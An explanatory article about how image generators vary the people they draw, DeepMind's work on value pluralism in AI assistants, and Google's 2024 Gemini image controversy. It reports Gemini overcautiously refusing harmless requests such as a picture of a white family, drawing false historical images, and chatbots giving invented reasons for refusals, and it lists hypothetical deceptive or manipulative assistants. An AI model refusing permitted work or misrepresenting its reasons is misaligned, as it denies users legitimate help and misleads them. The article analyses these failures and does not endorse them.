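# Google and DeepMind on value pluralism: AI assistant ethics and the Gemini image controversy

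## How image generators came to vary the people they draw

In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini app from drawing people, after users posted pictures it had made of racially varied Nazi-era soldiers and American Founding Fathers. Two months later, in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a long Google DeepMind paper, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) asked whose values an AI assistant should follow when people disagree. Both concern diversity, but the pictures involved racial diversity and the paper dealt with diversity of values, and the two are easy to confuse.

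Value alignment means making an AI system act on appropriate values. Gabriel and colleagues split this task into two parts. The technical part is how to get a system to act reliably on any given set of values or instructions. The moral part is which values those should be and how to choose them. An engineer could solve the technical part completely and still build a system that reliably acts on bad values.

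The moral part is hard largely because people disagree. A picture of a Muslim drinking alcohol will strike some people as harmless and others as an insult, and better engineering won't settle who is right. Value pluralism, in the sense that matters here, is the fact that people hold different and often conflicting values, together with the aim of treating those differences fairly. (Philosophers also use the phrase for the view that there are several basic goods which don't reduce to one. That is a separate claim.)

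### Three things called diversity

Diversity of depiction is variety in the apparent ethnicity, gender, age and other traits of the people a model draws. For example, twenty requests for a doctor might produce men and women of several ethnicities.

A company can also seek variety among its raters, the people it pays to judge a model's outputs so that it can train or test the model. For the Google DeepMind study *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people from 30 groups defined by gender, age and ethnicity, and collected roughly 20 to 30 harm ratings for each of 1,000 generated pictures. The raters agreed only weakly (0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement), though the researchers had deliberately chosen pictures that had already divided a panel of trained safety raters. Harm ratings differed slightly between groups. A woman's rating was higher than a man's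 with a probability of 0.55, and a Black rater's was higher than a White rater's with a probability of 0.57.

Variety can also apply to the values a model serves. Rastogi and colleagues use the term "pluralistic alignment" for the goal of letting people steer a model toward diverse and often conflicting values. Such an assistant might help a vegan and a deer hunter each plan a dinner that fits their own values. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time of the Gemini row, wanted the variety to come from having many assistants. Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) quoted him comparing the need for diverse assistants to the need for a diverse press.

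A model can draw every kind of face and still reflect a single set of values. If a company requires every picture of a crowd to show a mix of ethnicities, the same rule applies to users who welcome it and users who find it patronising, and neither group chose it. Conversely, a model that followed each user's stated wishes could still draw only white men for users who stated none. Hiring a varied group of raters guarantees neither varied faces nor respect for different values. If a developer trains the model on the average of all their scores, the average hides the minority's judgements.

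### From request to picture

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description. What most people use is a product built around such a model, and the other parts of the product matter a good deal to who ends up in the picture. In OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the company's safety report on the image model it added to ChatGPT, the steps are roughly these:

1. The user types a request. Automatic checks on the text, including lists of blocked terms, can lead to a refusal at this point.
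2. A language model, GPT-4, turns the request into a longer and more detailed prompt.
3. The image model draws from that longer prompt.
4. A classifier, a program that sorts pictures into acceptable and unacceptable, examines the result and may block it.

The second step is prompt rewriting: changing or adding to a user's request before it reaches the image model, usually out of the user's sight. Most of it has nothing to do with ethnicity. When Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, asked DALL·E 3 to "generate a banana", the rewritten prompt specified a ripe one, whole and unpeeled, on a white background. Google has a similar tool for developers who use its Imagen models. In the example from Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*, a one-line request for a raccoon in formal clothes, painted like a Van Gogh, grows into a paragraph about tailoring, brushstrokes and the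 direction of the light. The rewriter is on by default for several versions of Imagen 3 and 4, and developers get to see the rewritten text only if their own prompt was under 30 words. (None of this is evidence of how the Gemini app worked in early 2024.)

Short prompts leave almost everything open, and pictures come out better when something fills in the details. Whatever fills in the details of an object, such as a banana, can also fill in the details of a person.

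Newer products separate these steps less clearly. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) explains that the company built image generation directly into GPT-4o instead of passing prompts to a separate DALL·E model. According to OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, the product's thinking mode can search the web and reason about a basic prompt while producing the final picture. These products still have filters, but the filters target other things. The safety tests in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) cover sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and several other categories, and none of them measures who gets drawn.

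### Why "a CEO" comes out the same each time

The prompt "a CEO" is open-ended because neither the prompt nor its context specifies the person's traits, but the image model still has to draw someone with particular traits. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that generative models are trained to match the distribution of their training data, including its biases.

If nine in ten of the training pictures captioned "CEO" showed men, a model that matched its data perfectly would draw a man nine times in ten. A user who asked for four pictures would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing no women. No single picture would be wrong, so a user would notice the skew only by looking at many together.

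OpenAI kept DALL·E 2's training data private, so outsiders have had to study public collections instead. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to label some 200 million people in a set of about 400 million captioned images from the web. The software labelled about 42 percent of them male and 35 percent female. It labelled about 28 percent White, roughly four times the share of the next largest group, Black people, and could not assign an ethnicity to more than half.

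They also checked whether counts like these predict what a model draws. For each of more than two thousand words, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they calculated the share of women among captioned pictures that showed only men or only women. They then had Stable Diffusion, an open image model whose makers used closely related data, draw up to 100 usable pictures per word, and calculated the same share. A straight line relating the two shares accounted for a little over 60 percent of the variation between words, so the data explain most of the gender skew. The result for ethnicity was inconclusive, because too few captions paired these words with people who weren't white.

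Removing harmful images from training data can make a model's gender bias worse, as OpenAI found before it released DALL·E 2. Its engineers compared a model trained on the full dataset with one trained after violent and sexual images were filtered out. When prompted with "a ceo", the first model drew more men than women, while the second drew men almost exclusively. The filters had cut captions containing "woman" by 14 percent but those containing "man" by only 6 percent, probably in part because web images show women in sexualised settings more often.

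OpenAI explained its repair with the example of a dataset containing equal numbers of cats and dogs. If a filter removes half the cats and three quarters of the dogs, cats outnumber dogs two to one, so the engineers count each remaining dog twice. The same method, applied to people, brought the change in the frequency of both words down to about 1 percent. But it only restored the balance of the original web images, in which "a ceo" already mostly meant a man. OpenAI called fixing that a difficult problem and did not cover it in the post.

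The skew hasn't gone away, though its direction varies. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, generated 3,200 pictures from prompts like "a person, photorealistic", using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. With both models, more than 96 percent of the people looked white, but Google's drew more women and OpenAI's drew more men. Naming an occupation skews gender more strongly. In *Exposing Blindspots* (2025), gender-neutral prompts gave mostly male CEOs and mostly female nurses, and only teachers were close to evenly split. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) compared five image models and found that DALL·E 3 drew mostly Asian people by default, while Google's Imagen tended to draw CEOs, software engineers and teachers as white. If pictures from the web alone set the defaults, the models would probably agree more, so some of the difference presumably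 comes from choices the companies made after collecting the pictures.

### OpenAI's hidden words

On 18 July 2022, OpenAI announced a new technique to reduce bias in DALL·E 2 in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*. The technique was "applied at the system level" when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". After the change, users in OpenAI's internal tests were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. This figure measures only the diversity of the people depicted, not whether the pictures suited the requests. OpenAI did not explain in the announcement how the technique worked.

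Users worked out the method within days. Andy Baio, a writer and programmer, gave DALL·E 2 the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells". *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) recounts that the resulting images showed people holding signs with words like "woman", "black" and "Asian" on them. The most likely explanation was that OpenAI was adding those words to the end of the prompt, and the image model was drawing them on the sign. Richard Zhang of Adobe Research got an image of a Black woman with a sign reading "BLACK". An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed the method to New Scientist, which reported it in *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022). When a prompt described a generic person, the system added a race and gender, with weights based on the world's population.

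Offert and Phan wrote of OpenAI's approach, "It did not fix the model but the user." That description is fair, because the image model kept the same defaults while OpenAI added words to people's prompts without telling them. But the criticism needs to be weighed against the alternatives. The Washington Post pointed out that such rules cost far less than filtering billions of captioned images or retraining a model late in its development. They also work as intended for a great many ordinary requests.

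Margaret Mitchell, who used to co-lead Google's ethical AI team, gave The Washington Post the example of "portrait of a chef" while guessing at what Gemini might be doing. The rule finds a word for a person but none for race or gender, so it adds a random term and sends on "portrait of a chef who is Indigenous". The next user's chef might be South Asian, or a woman. Each picture fits the request, since a chef can be anybody, and over many requests the chefs become more varied.

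The same rule also changes "portrait of a signer of the Declaration of Independence", because the prompt mentions a person and contains no word for race or gender. The image model receives "portrait of a signer of the Declaration of Independence who is Indigenous" and draws exactly that, but the picture is false because all 56 signers were white men. The rule checks only the words in the prompt, so it misses this historical fact. Worse, the user can't see the addition, so the picture looks like the company's idea of 1776.

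Many requests fall in between. Baum and Villasenor give the example of street scenes in Reykjavik and Tokyo, which should show roughly the people one would meet there. If an image generator drew people in proportion to the world's population, more than a third of the pedestrians in Reykjavik would be Chinese or Indian.

A rule that can't take context into account needs either a long list of exceptions or a model that can. OpenAI chose the second option for DALL·E 3 in 2023, using GPT-4 to rewrite users' prompts. Early testers had been getting people who were mostly white, young and female, so the company changed GPT-4's instructions to make it describe more varied people when a request didn't specify these traits. This worked better than adding random words, but the results were still erratic. In tests in March and April 2024, Baum and Villasenor found that "a group of rich people" could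 become "a diverse group of elegantly dressed people", while the rewritten prompts for plain "rich people" didn't mention diversity, and the pictures mostly didn't show it. A second round of rewriting had scored better in OpenAI's own tests, but the company launched without it because it added delay and complexity.

OpenAI warned in its October 2023 report that automatically rewriting a prompt may alter its meaning, and described early versions that had added people to scenes where nobody had asked for any. Gemini began drawing people about four months later.

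## DeepMind's view of value alignment when people disagree

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, and colleagues published their paper on 19 April 2024. Gabriel and Geoff Keeling of Google wrote chapter 5, which is about whose values an assistant should follow.

Nothing in the chapter indicates that it is Google's reply to the Gemini pictures, despite the timing. Gabriel and Keeling give two examples of chatbots that went wrong, both from Microsoft. Tay picked up racist language from its users, and Bing Chat became threatening and manipulative. They don't mention the Gemini pictures. They are mainly concerned with future assistants that act on people's behalf, for example by booking their flights, though much of the argument also applies to image generators. Time's *Iason Gabriel*, a profile of the philosopher, reported that the paper would influence how Google designs new AI systems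 and the rules that govern them.

### Why an assistant shouldn't simply obey

People sometimes ask for things that would hurt them, or ask because they have their facts wrong. This is a problem for the obvious proposal that an assistant should follow its user's instructions as the user meant them. For example, someone who believes that a three-week water fast cures diabetes would be badly served by an assistant that gave them a schedule for one.

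Preferences are little better, at least the kind that companies infer from clicks. People may click on things that don't benefit them. Their preferences can also be based on bad information or limited to what they think they can get. A system that learns to satisfy those preferences can also harm other people, as when a feed designed to hold attention spreads misinformation.

Gabriel and Keeling also see a danger in an assistant that works out what is really good for its user and does that, because a person who depends on wise and kind software may no longer be running their own life. Under their test, which tries to avoid both dangers, an assistant is aligned with its user when it provides a benefit the user asked for, in the way the user expects.

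A flattering chatbot fails this test because it does the user no good. An assistant that cancels a pizza order on health grounds fails because nobody asked it to, and one that responds to a request for a diet plan by locking the smart fridge fails because nobody would expect that. Rewriting an image prompt to specify a ripe banana passes easily, but changing who is in the picture without telling the user is more doubtful.

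The best-known alternative at the time was a 2021 proposal by Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic that assistants should be helpful, honest and harmless. Gabriel and Keeling think this formula has worked well for chatbots but gives too little guidance when people's interests collide. For example, if an assistant gets its user the last appointment at a clinic, somebody else goes without. The formula also doesn't settle what to do when a person's wishes clash with their health. Under it, honesty matters mainly because it serves people's interests, but truth and justice may matter in their own right.

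### Four parties and eight failures

The user test covers only one relationship. An assistant should be, in the chapter's words, "loyal but not too loyal", because users can use a helpful one to harm other people. Gabriel and Keeling therefore treat alignment as a "tetradic", or four-party, relation between the assistant, the user, the developer and society. Developers usually want to please users, but corporate developers also have to make money and state developers have national goals. Society includes people who never use the assistant. The assistant counts as a party because its training may give it goals that differ from the user's.

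On this view an assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party at the expense of another, or if it does harm that benefits nobody. The chapter lists eight kinds of misalignment, which in concrete terms might look like this:

1. The assistant over the user: a system trained to satisfy people steers them towards tastes that are easier to satisfy.
2. The assistant over society: a system wins its user's trust with a false story, which the user then passes on to thousands of others.
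3. The user over society: a property developer has an assistant flood a planning consultation with letters from invented residents.
4. The developer over the user: a company tunes a companion app to make lonely subscribers feel guilty about logging off.
5. The developer over society: a company rushes out a model that helps with cyberattacks, because a rival is about to launch.
6. Society over the user: a government makes assistants refuse to discuss a lawful protest, citing national security.
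7. Harm to the user that helps nobody: an assistant misreads a prescription and tells a patient to take a double dose.
8. Harm to society that helps nobody: a fault in a hiring tool marks down good applicants from one region, so employers lose out as well.

An assistant could favour one of the four parties (the assistant itself, the user, the developer and society) over another in twelve ways, but the list contains only six, all at the expense of the user or society. Gabriel and Keeling deliberately leave out at least two of the others. In one, strong privacy protections please users but ruin the developer's business, and they call the product value-aligned but commercially unviable. In the other, a user ignores the goal that an assistant is pushing. They see nothing morally wrong with this because they assume that such assistants have no moral standing. They leave open whether avoiding all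 eight failures is enough to make an assistant aligned, or only the minimum.

The scheme covers what a developer owes its users in less detail. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) argues that work on assistants has concentrated on how the AI treats the user and left the developer's side underdeveloped. Lange criticizes the field more than Gabriel and Keeling, whose 2025 article kept the scheme's four parties. Lange credits them with identifying in that article the failure in which an AI system advances its developer's interests at the user's expense, and sets out to specify the underlying duties.

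Lange borrows four duties from the law on trustees and other people who hold power over someone else's interests: loyalty, care, good faith and candour. A trustee who puts a client's money into a business that the trustee also profits from has breached the duty of loyalty even if the investment does well. Likewise, a developer that lets its interest in keeping people hooked shape an assistant's behaviour wrongs its users even if no one is harmed. The chapter's list of failures would not easily cover that case, because each failure requires someone to lose out. But Lange's duties apply only where users come to rely on an assistant over time, so they would probably not cover someone who makes a single picture.

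### What counts as disproportionate

Any useful assistant favours its user over strangers to some degree, and any company that charges for an assistant favours itself a little over the user. So anyone applying the first six items on the list must first decide how much favouritism is too much.

If an assistant draws the picture of a Muslim drinking alcohol, an offended viewer can say that the assistant has favoured its user at society's expense. If it refuses, the user can say that it has favoured society at the user's expense. Both complaints fit the list equally well, so the list can't be used to decide which of them is right.

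Applying John Stuart Mill's harm principle shifts the argument from what is proportionate to what is harmful, without resolving it. The principle is that people should be free to act as they wish unless they harm others, and Gabriel and Keeling note that several commentators on AI rely on something like it. They define harm as injury, or as damage to important interests that people have a right to. Offence alone would probably not qualify, so under the principle the assistant should draw the picture. But a viewer may reply that the picture feeds contempt for Muslims and that this damages their interests.

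Gabriel and Keeling argue that in many cases intuition is enough to recognize misalignment, as with an app that preys on lonely people. In other cases, alignment should be judged by principles that people have agreed on through a fair process of social deliberation and actively endorse. These principles may vary with the activity, local customs and the context, so a rule about pictures of religious people could differ between Cairo and Copenhagen. They would also do more than weigh one person's gain against another's loss. For example, if an honest answer to one person would expose another's medical history, the second person's right to privacy may rule out that answer, however useful it is.

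In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel (2025) criticised both the view that AI should follow human intentions and the view that it should be helpful, honest and harmless, arguing that they give too little guidance when a system affects several parties and don't take seriously the need to justify the system to the people it affects. Since those people disagree about what is valuable, Gabriel concluded that AI systems should align with whatever principles fair processes produce.

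The 2024 chapter suggests several ways to find such principles. A developer could ask representative samples of the public, or the communities that a technology affects most, what rules the technology should follow. The developer could have people debate the rules before they choose. It could also start from existing social practices, such as the norms of good conversation, and then criticise and improve them.

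It could also ask people what they would choose in an imagined situation. In John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in political philosophy, people choose principles for a society without knowing what position they will occupy in it. People choosing a rule about religious pictures would not know whether they would be a devout Muslim, a satirist or somebody who doesn't care, so they would have a reason to treat all three decently. According to *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, choosing principles also has a practical advantage over judging cases one at a time, because the public can understand and examine a principle more easily than a huge dataset of individual choices.

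Google DeepMind (2020) had earlier pointed to human rights as a possible area of agreement, since they have wide international support and can be justified within African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. That may work for torture or slavery, but it's less promising for pictures. LaCroix (2026) points out in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that values everybody shares tend to be too abstract for engineers to use as a target. Almost everyone favours fairness, for example, including people on both sides of most arguments about who should appear in a picture.

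### A process that hardly exists

Developers have to choose now, because if a company sets no rule for prompts like "a CEO", its training data determines the output.

Gabriel and Keeling describe the principles developers use in training as often non-transparent, and as a mixture of developers' private decisions and material from policy guidelines, legal protocols and human rights documents. Two years later, *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) found that, with few exceptions, alignment techniques still allowed no meaningful public participation.

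Published principles leave many decisions to whoever applies them. Suppose a company tells its raters to prefer answers that are helpful and inoffensive, and a user asks for a joke about priests. A rater who prefers the funnier answer ranks helpfulness above inoffensiveness, and one who prefers the blander answer does the reverse. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) calls this room for judgement "alignment discretion" and compares the people and programs that exercise it to judges, though judges usually have to give reasons for their decisions.

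A standard of fair process seems useful for comparing ways of making a rule, even if nobody has met the standard yet, but it doesn't tell engineers which rule to write. No country runs a perfectly fair election, yet people can tell a decent one from a rigged one. A defender of fair process could say that, in the same way, a company that publishes its rule for drawing people and consults those it affects does better than one that secretly adds words to prompts.

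Even if a fair process existed, it might not be enough. LaCroix, replying to Gabriel and Keeling's 2025 article, grants that agreement on a procedure can reduce conflict over whose interests count, but two other problems remain. Suppose a citizens' assembly decides that pictures of people should be respectful and accurate. The developer must still turn those words into scores that it can train a model on, and the scores may miss what the assembly meant. The assembly may also have no way to inspect the model and find out. LaCroix also doubts that real institutions can be fully fair, because some participants will always have more power and expertise than others.

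In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue that three alignment methods now in use do not make a morally controversial output legitimate when reasonable people disagree about it. The methods are crowdsourcing, training on human ratings, and constitutional AI, which trains a model on written principles.

These objections weaken Gabriel and Keeling's solution, but not their argument that one is needed. Gabriel and Keeling predict that people will keep asking developers of powerful assistants, "Who gave you the right to decide?" A company can't answer that question by saying the fair process isn't ready.

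### What averaging raters hides

One answer companies can already give is that they asked their raters. Gabriel and Keeling see two weaknesses in this. The raters may be quite unlike the people who use the model, especially if the company sells it worldwide. And when a developer combines the raters' scores into one, the majority's view can override the others.

The second problem is that an average can hide a minority's ratings. Suppose ten people rate a picture for harm on a scale from 1 to 5. Eight see nothing wrong and give it 1, while two find it vicious and give it 5. The average is 1.8, so the picture passes as safe. If those two are the only raters from the group the picture mocks, the developer has lost the ratings it most needed. Adding a few more members of that group barely moves the average as long as they remain a minority.

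The chapter mentions possible fixes, including careful sampling, jury-style voting that keeps dissenting judgements separate, and simulated deliberation. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) reports, however, that simulations run on language models still fall short of standards for deliberation and representation on contested ethical questions.

The 2025 study by Rastogi and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and Google Research, gives a sense of how much disagreement the averages hide. Their dataset, DIVE, consists of pictures paired with the prompts that produced them, drawn from a public collection of attempts to get unsafe pictures out of image models. Each pair already had six verdicts, one from the person who submitted it and five from raters trained in safety policy, and the researchers first chose pairs whose verdicts were evenly split. The low agreement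 among the study's own raters therefore applies to hard cases, not to generated pictures in general.

The gap between Black and White raters was modest and depended on the question. When the researchers asked "How harmful do you find this?", the probability that a Black rater gave the higher score was 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. It fell to 0.53 when they asked how harmful other people would find the picture. Guessing an individual's rating from their ethnicity would be only a little more accurate than chance.

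Combining age and ethnicity revealed more than looking at each separately. The researchers divided the agreement within each group by the group's agreement with everyone else, so a figure above 1 means that members agree more with one another than with outsiders. The figure was 1.12 for all Black raters and 1.04 for the youngest generation, but almost 1.4 for young Black raters. A company that recruited raters for age and ethnicity separately could easily end up with very few young Black raters.

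To see how this affects ordinary safety testing, the researchers repeatedly drew five ratings per picture from one group and five from everybody else, then averaged each set. The South Asian, Latinx and Black groups each flagged as biased 24 to 28 pictures that the other raters would probably have passed, about one in eighteen of the 450 bias cases.

The researchers compared the verdicts of three standard safety checks: the trained policy raters and two automatic classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma. All three passed the same 307 of the 450 bias cases, and all three flagged only 16. Measured against the DIVE raters, all three missed bias at a high rate, though the policy raters and LlavaGuard did better on violent and sexual pictures.

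To set the benchmark for each picture, the researchers took the higher of each person's two harm scores (their own view and their guess about others' views), then used the most common result. Taking the higher score makes pictures look more harmful, and using the most common result can hide a minority's views, just as an average does. The researchers also had no demographic information about the policy raters, so they couldn't tell whether those raters missed cases because of their training or their backgrounds.

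A model might be able to stand in for human raters when people from every group can't rate every picture. The researchers gave the rating task to a small version of Gemma, Google's open model, and told it to answer as, for example, an Asian woman over 44. They then compared its ranking of the pictures with the order in the human ratings, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The score was 0.23, compared with 0.024 when the prompt named no group. Adding examples of human ratings didn't help, and 0.23 is still a weak match. None of the three set-ups had the model answer as someone from the wrong group, so the improvement may come partly from having it play any person at all.

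The study also doesn't address whom a model should draw by default. The raters scored pictures one at a time, each alongside its prompt, so a model that drew every CEO as a white man might never get a bad score.

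## The Gemini images of February 2024 and Google's response

Google added image generation to its chatbot Bard on 1 February 2024 and renamed the chatbot Gemini a week later. The pictures came from Imagen 2, a text-to-image model developed by Google DeepMind. Google's launch announcement, *New and better ways to create images with Imagen 2*, described limits on violent, offensive and sexual pictures and filters against pictures of named people. It also reported "extensive adversarial testing", in which testers try to provoke bad results.

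### The pictures and the refusals

Complaints spread on X in the third week of February. One popular post showed four results for "a portrait of a Founding Father of America". According to The Washington Post, all four men wore colonial clothes, but one was Native American, one Black, one Asian and the fourth also dark-skinned. The same account showed Vikings as a Black woman and a non-white man, and popes as an Indian woman and a Black man. Robertson reported in The Verge's *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis* that a colleague had asked for a German soldier from 1943 and got what looked like a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman. The Week's *Artificial history* reports that Gemini also drew Google's founders, two white men, as Asian.

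It's hard to say how common this was, because people post strange pictures rather than ordinary ones. When Robertson asked for the Founding Fathers on 21 February, the results were almost all white men. But a request for a US senator from the 1800s produced what looked like Black and Native American women. Shortly before Google turned the feature off, the Post's reporter got pictures of white people when asking for an engineer, a teacher, a handsome man and several other subjects.

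Gemini also refused requests for pictures of white people. In tests described in Fox Business' *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures*, it declined to show a white person on the grounds that this would reinforce harmful stereotypes. It also declined to show a Black person, but offered and then supplied pictures celebrating Black people's achievements. It supplied such pictures for Native Americans and Asians too, but not for white people. When one user on X asked for a picture of a white family, Gemini replied that it couldn't make images specifying race, but it fulfilled the same user's request for a Black family.

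The wording of these refusals is poor evidence of Google's rules, since a chatbot can generate a plausible reason unrelated to the real one. The unequal treatment is better evidence, even from a handful of requests, because users could produce it by changing a single word in the prompt.

On Wednesday 21 February, Google responded that drawing a wide range of people was "generally a good thing" for a product used around the world, but that Gemini was "missing the mark here". That night, according to Ars Technica, Elon Musk posted a cartoon with the label "Woke Racist" beside the logos of Gemini and OpenAI. Google stopped Gemini from drawing people on Thursday morning, Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*.

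### Raghavan's two causes

The day after the pause, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) apologised and gave two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*.

One problem was that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people without allowing for cases that clearly shouldn't show a range. This led to over-diversification, which means varying people's traits where the request or its context fixes them. Google had been trying to prevent under-diversification, in which a model draws a narrow range of people although the request leaves the range open.

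The other cause, Raghavan wrote, was that the model had become far more cautious over time than Google intended, and it refused harmless prompts because it misclassified them as sensitive. This explains the refusals but not the false pictures, which came from the tuning. The two faults need separate fixes, because a model trained to depict German soldiers of 1943 accurately may still refuse to draw a white family.

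Caution alone doesn't fully explain the refusals. If Gemini had only become more cautious about race, it should have refused the request for a Black family as well. Something must have made the word "white" more likely to trigger a refusal, and Raghavan didn't identify it. He also didn't explain what "over time" meant for a feature that was three weeks old.

Manyika and Hsiao made a related point about Gemini's answers in general in *An overview of the Gemini app* (July 2024). They wrote that the app may give the impression of bias if it wrongly refuses a question about one side of an issue but answers the same question about the other. But if it keeps making such mistakes about the same side, its treatment of users is biased, whatever the cause.

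### What Google admitted and what others inferred

In his post, Raghavan referred only to "tuning", which could mean further training of a model or changes to its instructions. He did not mention prompt rewriting. Outsiders inferred it, partly because OpenAI had added hidden words to prompts in 2022.

Margaret Mitchell offered The Washington Post two guesses about the cause. Gemini might have been adding hidden ethnic terms to prompts, or it might have been making ten pictures, ranking them by skin tone and showing the four with the darkest-skinned people. The first guess better explains the Founding Fathers images. Without added terms, an image model would probably draw ten white men in wigs, so ranking the pictures would not produce a Native American in a headdress.

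Ars Technica reported that Gemini "seems to" insert such terms, and mentioned a user who claimed to have got Gemini to describe the system. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* presents the rewriting as fact and says it also caused the refusals, but Raghavan attributed the refusals to a separate cause.

The most detailed account is Mike Solana's *Google's Culture of Fear*, published by Pirate Wires, an outlet openly hostile to Google's diversity policies. Solana's unnamed sources said Gemini passed each image request to a smaller language model, which turned "show me an auto mechanic" into several prompts, each for a mechanic of a different ethnicity. Google had trained this smaller model on examples written by a third model, which followed several pages of instructions about diversity. The sources also said people had warned the Gemini team about over-diversification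 before the launch.

Solana's account is compatible with Raghavan's, since training a rewriting model would count as tuning, but Raghavan's post doesn't confirm it. If Solana is right, Google already had a component that could in principle have recognised a historical request, but trained it badly.

### Google's rule applied to four prompts

Raghavan also set out what Gemini should have done. When a request leaves people's traits open, it should show a range. When a request names a type of person, or places people in a particular cultural or historical context, the picture should accurately reflect the request. Applied to four prompts, the rule gives these results:

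- **Someone walking a dog.** Nothing in the prompt fixes the person's traits, so Gemini should show a range.
- **A white veterinarian with a dog.** The user has fixed the ethnicity and nothing else. Four pictures could still show men and women of different ages.
- **A German soldier in 1943.** The prompt doesn't mention race or gender, but the army and the date more or less settle both. Germany did raise some units of Indian and Arab soldiers, so a non-white soldier isn't impossible. But a user who doesn't mention those units presumably wants a typical soldier, who was a white man.
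- **A pope.** The Catholic Church bars women from the office, so the pope should be a man. His ethnicity is harder. Nearly all past popes were European, but The Washington Post pointed out that several cardinals then considered contenders were Black men from African countries. The rule doesn't specify whether to draw the popes there have been or the popes there could be.

The picture of an Indian woman as pope breaks the rule, but the picture of a Black man as pope is defensible. The prompt "a medieval pope" would have been easier to judge.

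### Which range?

Even for the dog walker, the rule requires a range of people but doesn't specify which range. Jack Krawczyk, who led product management for Gemini, gave one answer during the controversy when he wrote on X that Google designed its image generation to "reflect our global user base" and would keep doing so for open-ended prompts. At least four ranges are possible, and they give quite different results. Suppose a user in Norway asks for twenty pictures of a nurse.

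| Range | What the user would see |
|---|---|
| The world's population | About ten men, and about seven people who are Chinese or Indian |
| The user's country | About ten men, and mostly white people |
| The occupation as it is | Mostly women, with ethnicities that depend on whose nurses the developer counts |
| Equal shares | Ten men, and the same number of people from each ethnic group on the developer's list |

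Each option has problems. Matching an occupation's actual demographics reproduces any discrimination that shaped them. If every group gets an equal share, the result depends on how the developer defines the groups. With five groups, one of them Asian, a fifth of the nurses would be Asian. Splitting that group into East Asian and South Asian would make six groups and raise the Asian share to a third.

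Krawczyk's answer comes closest to the world's population but isn't the same, since image generation launched only in English and Gemini's users weren't representative of humanity. Knowing who uses Gemini also doesn't show whom those users want to see in its images. A user in Norway and a user in Nigeria might each want nurses who look like the ones at their local hospital, and a worldwide mix would suit neither.

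Casey Newton of Platformer gave a better argument for mixing. A chatbot often has no information about who is using it, so showing several different people in one batch makes it more likely that at least one picture suits the user. Dave Willner, who used to run trust and safety at OpenAI, told Newton that these systems need to depict the present accurately, and that not all CEOs are white men. His point sounds more like an argument for showing the occupation as it is than for mixing.

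The choice also affects how often a group goes missing from a small batch. Some of the first complaints were about pictures of "an American woman". If six in ten American women are white and the system draws each picture independently in that proportion, a batch of four will contain no white woman about 3 percent of the time (0.4 to the fourth power). If it draws from the world's population instead, and perhaps 15 percent of people count as white, about half of all batches will contain none. So a rule meant to represent everybody could have produced many of those complaints, but it couldn't have produced the refusals.

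### Pichai's memo

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote to staff on 27 February, and Semafor's *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’* (2024) printed the memo in full. Pichai wrote that some of Gemini's responses had "offended our users and shown bias", and called this completely unacceptable. He did not specify which responses were biased or against whom. Raghavan had called the pictures inaccurate, embarrassing and in some cases offensive, but had not used the word "bias".

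The memo covered text as well as pictures. Gemini had compared Musk's influence on society with Hitler's. According to NPR's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results 'offended our users'*, when a user asked whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm, Gemini answered that it was difficult to say. By the time NPR reported this, Gemini's answer was instead about the millions of deaths Stalin caused.

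Gemini's text answers look like a similar mistake, though Pichai did not say what caused them. Declining to take sides makes sense on a question about tax rates, where reasonable people disagree. Gemini also declined on a question where hardly anyone thinks both sides have a case, much as it had varied people's ethnicity in images of historical groups that had little ethnic variety.

Pichai promised structural changes, updated product guidelines, better launch processes, more thorough evaluation and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system fail), and technical recommendations. Much of the list concerns catching bad outputs, but it doesn't cover how Google would decide which outputs are bad. Pichai also didn't propose asking the public, which is roughly what Gabriel and Keeling recommended two months later.

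Pichai cited Google's record of providing "helpful, accurate, and unbiased information" and wrote that its AI products had to take the same approach. That standard works for the German soldier, since there are facts about the German army, but not for "a CEO", because a picture of an imaginary CEO isn't information about anybody and people disagree about which mix would be unbiased. It also fits poorly with Raghavan's post from four days earlier, in which he described Gemini as a creativity and productivity tool that might not always be reliable and recommended Google Search for high-quality information on news and contested topics.

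The memo was internal, and in a letter dated 3 June (U.S. Senate, 2024), the Republican senators Cynthia Lummis, Mike Lee and J.D. Vance complained that Google still hadn't made a public statement about the text answers. They asked whether Google would put factual accuracy ahead of "ideological viewpoints" in training.

### Bias, erasure and intent

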